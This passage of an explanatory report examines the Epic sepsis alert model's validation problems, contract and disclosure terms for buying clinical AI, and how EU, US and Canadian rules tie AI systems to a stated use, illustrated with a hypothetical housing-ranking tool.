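Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the prediction. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Of the flags the model raised before such an order, 5% were correct, about the same as picking patients at random, since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis. All three AUCs are accurate, and a vendor could honestly quote the 0.87.

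The two Michigan studies cover the same hospital and overlapping dates, so they are not independent. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model caught too few cases to be useful in two county emergency departments in Texas. The Hospitalist reported that alerts at another hospital often came after doctors had begun ordering antibiotics.

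Other evidence favours the model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a trial that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without the alerts. Patients whose doctors saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner. Epic's director of nursing said the difference was almost an hour in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, though that is the vendor's account. The alarm may help more in an emergency department, where staff have only just met the patient, than on a ward where they already suspect sepsis.

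Because the model only advises, staff could make up for many of its errors. A nurse could dismiss a false alarm after a quick check, and doctors still treated patients the model had missed. If the software had instead ordered antibiotics by itself whenever the score reached 6, and nobody else had been looking for sepsis, patients in the 2021 study would have received needless antibiotics in 6,128 stays and gone untreated in 1,709. The results would probably have been even worse, because some of the model's accuracy came from doctors' own orders, which would disappear from the record if the hospital stopped relying on doctors to suspect sepsis. A buyer who wants to automate a decision therefore has to check whether the system's accuracy depends on the people it would replace.

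### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

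| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so it depends much less on the doctors' orders. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were also roughly accurate this time.

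But a hospital can't set its alert threshold from the vendor's AUC, even if that AUC is accurate. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours, unless the software silences repeat alerts.

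All four health systems in the study had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. They also counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whom both the staff and the model overlooked do not appear as misses. They did not test whether the alerts reduce deaths.

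In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Checks a buyer can make

A hospital can run most of the Michigan test before it switches on the alerts. It can ask the vendor to score past patients, then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. It should count only scores from before staff ordered a test or treatment, since later scores make the model look better than it is. About 100 sepsis cases are enough to estimate the share the model catches to within 10 percentage points. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, the hospital would need about 1,400 stays.

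Past records can't be used to find problems with live data, so a silent trial should come next, ideally before anybody relies on the alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

The hospital then needs a threshold that reflects its own costs. If checking a patient costs c and finding an overlooked case is worth V, an alert is worthwhile when the chance of finding such a case exceeds c/V. If a check costs $20, the chance must exceed 2% when finding a case early is worth $1,000, or 4% when it is worth $500. In the 2021 study the chance was 183 in 6,971, or 2.6%, so the alerts would have been worthwhile on average at $1,000 but not at $500. Most people would value starting sepsis treatment early at far more than $1,000, which makes the old model look better than its 33% suggests. However, this calculation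 assumes one check for each flagged stay, and that nurses keep responding after dozens of false alarms. Patients who score just above the threshold are also less likely to have sepsis than the average flagged patient, so the hospital should compare their chance with c/V separately.

Buyers should ask for results by illness as well as by demographic group, because these can reveal problems that the overall result hides. The first version did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre could have asked about this before adopting the alarm. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found no marked differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that went with different rates of sepsis.

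Even a model that passes these checks can deteriorate later. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, or the hospital may have had more very sick patients. Counting alerts cannot show which explanation is right, so a hospital also has to track how many alerts are correct.

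### Putting the checks into a contract

Buyers have the most power to insist on these checks before they sign a contract. The US government sets terms for its own purchases in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum covers contracts that federal agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, except those for national security systems. The OECD's entry on the memorandum (2026) still described it as the government's guidance in May 2026.

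The memorandum does not bind private hospitals, but they could adapt it. The sepsis terms in the table are illustrations.

| Term | Example for a sepsis alarm | What M-25-22 tells agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated and excluded uses | Alerts for adult patients, but no use for children and no automatic treatment orders | Identify foreseeable uses, especially high-impact ones, before buying |
| Error limits | The alarm catches at least 60% of cases before staff suspect them, and at least 20% of flagged patients have sepsis | Encouraged to require performance standards |
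| Access for testing | The vendor computes scores for a year of past patients whom the hospital selects | Must test with data that resemble real use and that the vendor should not be able to see |
| Notice of updates | The hospital gets 60 days' notice, tests the new version and can return to the old one | Encouraged to require that new versions meet the standards or that the vendor restores the old one |
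| Incident reports | The vendor warns all customers within a week of learning of a serious fault | Not among the listed contract terms |
| Suspension and exit | The hospital can switch off the alarm without penalty and keep its alert records | Set criteria for retiring a system and limit the cost of changing vendors |

The rule on test data is the most useful of these. A vendor who has seen the test cases can adjust the model to them, and the model will then perform better on the test than on new patients. The vendor must also give the agency enough access and time for the test. If the vendor runs the test instead, the agency must get enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where practicable.

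The terms on performance and updates are weaker because agencies can leave them out. For high-impact uses, a companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop or pause AI that does not meet minimum safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

The lack of a contract term on incident reports matters because each hospital sees only its own alerts, while the vendor hears from hundreds of customers. When Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, other hospitals using the same model could have benefited from a warning.

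A contract should specify which scores count toward its error limits and who decides whether a patient had sepsis. If it had required only an AUC of at least 0.8, Epic could have counted scores from the whole stay, for which the first version had an AUC of 0.87. Wong and colleagues' results do not show whether the second version would meet the 60% limit in the table, because they counted scores up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and staff may have suspected it earlier. At the thresholds they used, the alarm at Michigan would have failed the 20% limit, since only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

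The limits also have to allow for chance. If the alarm catches 60% of cases on average, it will catch fewer than 60 in almost half of yearly checks on 100 cases. The hospital could instead reserve the right to suspend the alarm if it catches fewer than 50 of the 100. An alarm that catches 60% on average would fall that low about 2% of the time, and one that catches only 40% would do so about 97% of the time.

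Payment terms can undermine all of this. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI in six states to review requests for treatment, and the vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied requests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary, reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. In the first three months, the government demanded corrections from four of the six vendors, partly over denials that appeared to be wrong. It could do this because it was checking their work, but paying vendors for correct decisions would have given them less reason to deny valid requests.

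### The end of a federal disclosure rule

To write such a contract, a hospital must know what it is buying. Since January 2025, makers of certified medical-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. They also include which uses are in and out of scope, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The disclosure requirement was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

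In December 2025, the federal health IT office (ONC) proposed dropping the disclosure and risk-management requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) objected, comparing the disclosures to a nutrition label. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back other parts of its plan. But the final rule of October 2026 still removes both requirements, effective 28 December.

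ONC's main reason is that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. It also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that developers will have more time for their customers' needs. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole rule, not just from the disclosures.

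The first reason is true but irrelevant, since a nurse answering an alarm has no time to read about training data. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee the software. The FDA does not review many of these tools, so Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts. That will also create work, because hundreds of hospitals now have to ask separately for facts that a developer can compile once for everyone.

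Disclosure has its own limits because the rule relied on developers to describe their products. A hospital that read only Epic's figures for the first version would still have expected too much of it. But if the hospital had also known that the training data came from three health systems and that antibiotics were among the inputs, it would have had good reasons to test the alarm.

### Hospitals that cannot afford to test

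Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Many small hospitals have no data scientists and few sepsis cases, so requiring each to repeat the Michigan study could leave them without tools that larger hospitals use.

A small test is still worth running. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year, 3.3% of them involving sepsis, has about 33 cases, too few for a precise estimate or for results by patient group. But if the vendor says the alarm catches 60% of cases and it actually catches a third, a test on 33 cases would reveal the difference about nine times in ten.

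Hospitals can also test together. The four health systems in the 2026 study each ran the same analysis on their own patients and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any of them. A group of small hospitals could share one analyst and the same software. They would still have to look at each hospital's results separately, because the right threshold differed so much between the four sites.

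Hospitals can't share bargaining power as easily. A rural hospital that keeps its records in Epic's software can hardly threaten to leave over one alarm, and a large vendor may refuse to negotiate special terms. Hospitals that buy through a group could ask for a standard contract, but the vendor can refuse that too. The disclosure rule gave small hospitals the same information as large ones without negotiation, so small hospitals lose the most when it ends. A hospital that gets neither the information nor a test can still keep the alerts switched off until a similar hospital publishes its results.

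## Laws that tie an AI system to a stated use

A hospital can write a sepsis alarm's permitted uses into its purchase contract, but only if the vendor agrees. Public rules can impose such limits without the vendor's agreement. The European Union's AI Act covers companies and public bodies, while an American memorandum and a Canadian directive each cover only the systems of their own federal government. Like the FDA's indications for use, all three tie duties to a system's purpose.

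| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canadian directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who defines the use? | The provider, usually the maker | The agency | The department |
| What needs testing? | Accuracy, robustness and security, for the intended purpose | Performance under realistic conditions | Data and model, for bias and other unfair effects |
| Who may stop the system? | The provider, the deployer or a national authority | The agency | The department |
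| What follows from a new use? | The deployer may become the legal provider | The agency has to reassess the system | The department has to update its impact assessment |

### The European Union's intended purpose

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider supplies it, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials all help define that purpose, so a vendor cannot easily use the instructions to exclude a use it advertises.

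The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could lower that accuracy, and which foreseeable misuses could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also give results for particular groups of people. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, so a provider could declare an error rate of 5% or 15% and argue that it suits the task.

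The deployer must follow the instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant to the purpose, and assign competent people to oversee the system. The deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed. A national authority can also order a system off the market. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

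A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, or if it takes a high-risk system beyond the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For example, a company that bought a program to summarise documents and used it to score job applicants would have to do the testing, documentation and risk management that the law normally requires of the provider. The original provider must help by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

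Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well companies comply.

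### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) as a companion to its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22. M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can still be high-impact even if a human reviews its output.

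The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including making medical diagnoses, identifying criminal suspects, and detecting benefit fraud. But it excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. A federal agency that built a copy of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, could therefore argue that none of the memorandum's safeguards applied.

Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in practice. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can send the model questions and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process and examines whether the data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named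 official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and, when appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. However, the memorandum gives them three ways to continue without meeting all of them:

- An official can determine that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact. The official must give the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB may ask to see.
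- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again each year.
- The agency can run a pilot of "limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer approves it. The memorandum does not set a maximum number of people or months.

Agencies must publish a summary and justification of every such determination and waiver. But the memorandum gives the public no legal rights, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot use the memorandum to make the agency stop.

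### What inventories and auditors found

Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk.

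The April deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the 28 agencies its reporters contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it had deployed. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop.

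Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards but also changed the status of several tools.

| Tool | Change in the inventory | Published reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks on travellers' own phones | No longer high-impact, and the safeguard entries removed | None |
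| Licence plate capture, in operation since September 2025 | Moved back to a pilot, and the safeguard entries removed | None |
| Search of visa records that uses face recognition | No longer high-impact | Officers do not use its output as a principal basis for decisions |
| An airport security tool called Answer Engine | Raised to high-impact | None |

The second change matters because pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. A tool that had been operating for months may fit the memorandum's description of a pilot, but the department did not explain how.

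Homeland Security also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The inventory does not show whether the tool failed a test, was no longer useful, or had become too controversial. If the department had published its reason, other agencies would have known whether to avoid similar tools.

A dispute over the phrase "principal basis" explains many of these classifications. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category. Agencies justified more than half of those changes by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 55 high-impact uses at Homeland Security and another 49 that the department presumed to be high-impact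 but then decided were not. One of the 49 is ELITE, which the outlet says helps immigration officers choose neighbourhoods to raid.

The same disagreement arose at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general pointed to an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed. The inspector general has the better argument, since fraud detection is on the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers could still have argued that investigators would not rely mainly on the pilot's flags, but they should have done so in a written determination.

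Auditors examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found no testing documents for four of them. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that staff said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. Five cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but without a record, an auditor cannot tell whether a test was good or whether it was done at all. The IRS promised to finish the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after the deadline.

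Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver, because they must report it to OMB within a month, whereas they can reclassify a system with a memo to their own chief AI officer.

The inventories may also leave systems out. According to internal records described by Lawfare, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. That gap predates the current memorandum, but a rule about high-impact systems cannot work if the agency does not list them.

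### Canada's impact score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. They must publish the results and update them if the system's function or scope changes. The directive applies even if the system only helps an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It also covers systems with hand-written rules, so a Canadian federal department would need to complete an assessment for a system like MiDAS.

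The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover topics such as the kind of decision, the algorithm, the data, and how long the effects last. Each answer earns points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The mitigation questions cover consultation, testing and other precautions. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%. The final score determines the system's impact level.

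| Final score | Level | Who makes the final decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–25% | 1 (little impact) | The system may decide alone |
| 26–50% | 2 (moderate impact) | The system may decide alone |
| 51–75% | 3 (high impact) | A person |
| 76–100% | 4 (very high impact) | A person |

Systems at levels 2 to 4 also need a peer review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Draft guidance in the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* adds that a level 4 system needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and management.

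The 15% reduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with a raw score of 55% is at level 3, but with enough mitigation points its score drops to about 47%, which is level 2. Good precautions justify more autonomy if they reduce errors. But many of the questions are about whether the department has a process, such as a plan for testing data quality, not how often the system is wrong. Two systems with the same score could therefore have very different error rates.

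There is little public evidence on Canadian compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of the assessments' release among the challenges. This suggests problems but does not measure them. Readers can check published assessments, but they would need a complete list of systems to know how many assessments are missing.

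### One housing tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a public body has 50 subsidised homes and 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in urgent need. It buys software that ranks applicants by urgency. Staff read the top 100 applications and make every offer themselves. In a test on past applications, the software put 80% of the urgent cases in the top 100.

The staff can correct mistakes among the 100 applications they read, but 20 urgent families are further down the list, so the system in effect refuses them without human review.

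In the European Union, this tool would be classed as high-risk if a city used it, because Annex III of the AI Act covers software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential assistance. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as this one does. The vendor would have to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, and the city would have to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before using it. A private landlord's tool is less clearly covered, because Annex III includes creditworthiness but does not mention tenancies.

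Suppose the city instead uses the tool to predict which applicants will fall behind on rent. The 80% figure does not apply to that prediction, and the city would probably become the tool's legal provider because it changed the purpose. It would then have to test the tool again and prepare the documentation itself. But the Act does not impose these duties until December 2027, so for now the city would mainly have to comply with data protection and equality law.

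The US memorandum names housing in its definition of high-impact AI and public housing in its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. If a federal agency ran the tool, the agency would have to test it, complete an impact assessment and provide a way to appeal. The ranking should count as a principal basis for decisions, even if officials argue that staff make the offers, because it alone determines the outcome for 900 applicants. However, the memorandum does not bind the local housing authorities that run most American public housing.

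In Canada, too, provinces and cities run most social housing, and the federal directive does not cover them. But a federal department that allocates homes to military families would have to complete the questionnaire. If the tool scored 55%, a person would have to make the final decision, as the department's staff already do. If mitigation points lowered the score to 47%, the department could let the tool allocate homes by itself, although it would still miss 20 of the 100 urgent cases.

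All three sets of rules require some human involvement in this example, but a person who makes the offers cannot help a family whose application nobody reads. The public body could have staff read a random 90 of the other 900 applications. If 20 of those 900 were urgent, the sample would contain two urgent cases on average, enough to reveal a problem over a few rounds. The European and American monitoring rules could support such a check, but none of the three sets of rules specifically requires it.

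### Models that have no single purpose

A rule that ties an AI system to a stated use is easier to apply to an eye-scan program than to a chatbot that can both rank housing applications and draft speeches. The chatbot's maker cannot test it on every task, and the staff who choose a task may not realise that it has legal consequences. For example, the Department of Energy first classed two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then reclassified both as not high-impact. Either label could be right, depending on how staff use the tools.

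The EU's solution can also put the duties on someone poorly equipped to fulfil them. If a chatbot's maker forbids high-risk uses and a small town uses it to rank applicants anyway, the town could become the provider and have no right to the maker's technical documents.

Defenders of purpose-based rules can reply that the town chose the chatbot's job, so the town should have to show that the chatbot can do it. The town can run the chatbot on 1,000 past applications and count the urgent cases it misses without knowing how the model works. If the town cannot run even that test, it should not use the chatbot to rank applicants. The EU also has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models, so the law does not rely entirely on deployers.

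This reply is convincing when an organisation deliberately adopts a tool for a particular task, but not when an employee pastes 40 applications into a chatbot and asks which look most urgent. In that case, nobody has registered a purpose or arranged a test. Organisations need technical limits for such cases, just as a coding agent needs permissions as well as instructions. A housing office could allow only a tested tool, not the general chatbot, to read applicants' files.

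### Organisations that assess themselves

In all three regimes, the organisation that wants to use or sell a system is usually the first to judge it. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own compliance. American agencies decide whether their own systems are high-impact, and Canadian departments fill in the questionnaires about theirs.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, criticises the American version. The memorandum leaves much to each agency's chief AI officer, but some of these officers have specialist staff while others combine the role with unrelated work. Agencies with few resources may therefore offer the weakest protection, even where their tools affect poor people most. Langevin also notes that the previous administration's rules required the chief AI officer or an advisory board to carry out a review, whereas now any agency employee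 who did not help develop the system may do so.

There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, because a hospital network and a tax agency face different risks, and Langevin accepts that each needs some freedom to judge its own. Requiring an outside body to approve all 3,600 federal uses would cause long delays, even for harmless tools. Public inventories and inspectors general can catch mistakes later, as they did at the SBA and the IRS. Stricter central rules would not guarantee compliance. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI policies had required.

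But relying on trust is a bad idea when an agency classifies its own systems, because deciding that a system is not high-impact removes all the other safeguards. An outside auditor could check only the systems that an agency has moved out of the high-impact category, which would be fairly cheap. At Homeland Security, that would mean checking 49 systems instead of 238. OMB could start by enforcing its existing rule that agencies publish a justification for each of these decisions.

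### Complete forms and untested systems

An agency can meet reporting requirements without showing that its AI system works. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory. But the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Describing a test plan might also take up the time an official needs to run the test.

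Defenders reasonably answer that legislators cannot choose one error rate for tools as different as a translation program and a fraud detector, so a law has to leave room for judgement. They also rightly add that paperwork makes someone responsible. An official who has to sign a statement accepting the risk may ask for results first, and the IRS auditors could tell that tests were missing only because they knew which documents should exist.

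Under either answer, a rule could still require the organisation to set its own limit in advance and publish the result. For the housing tool, the record could state that the ranking had to place at least 90 of 100 urgent cases in the top 100, that it placed 80 there in the test, and that the public body therefore did not use it. Such a record would be shorter than most impact assessments. The EU already requires providers to test against thresholds they set beforehand, but deployers need to see those thresholds as well as the accuracy figure to judge whether the provider set them low so that the product would pass.
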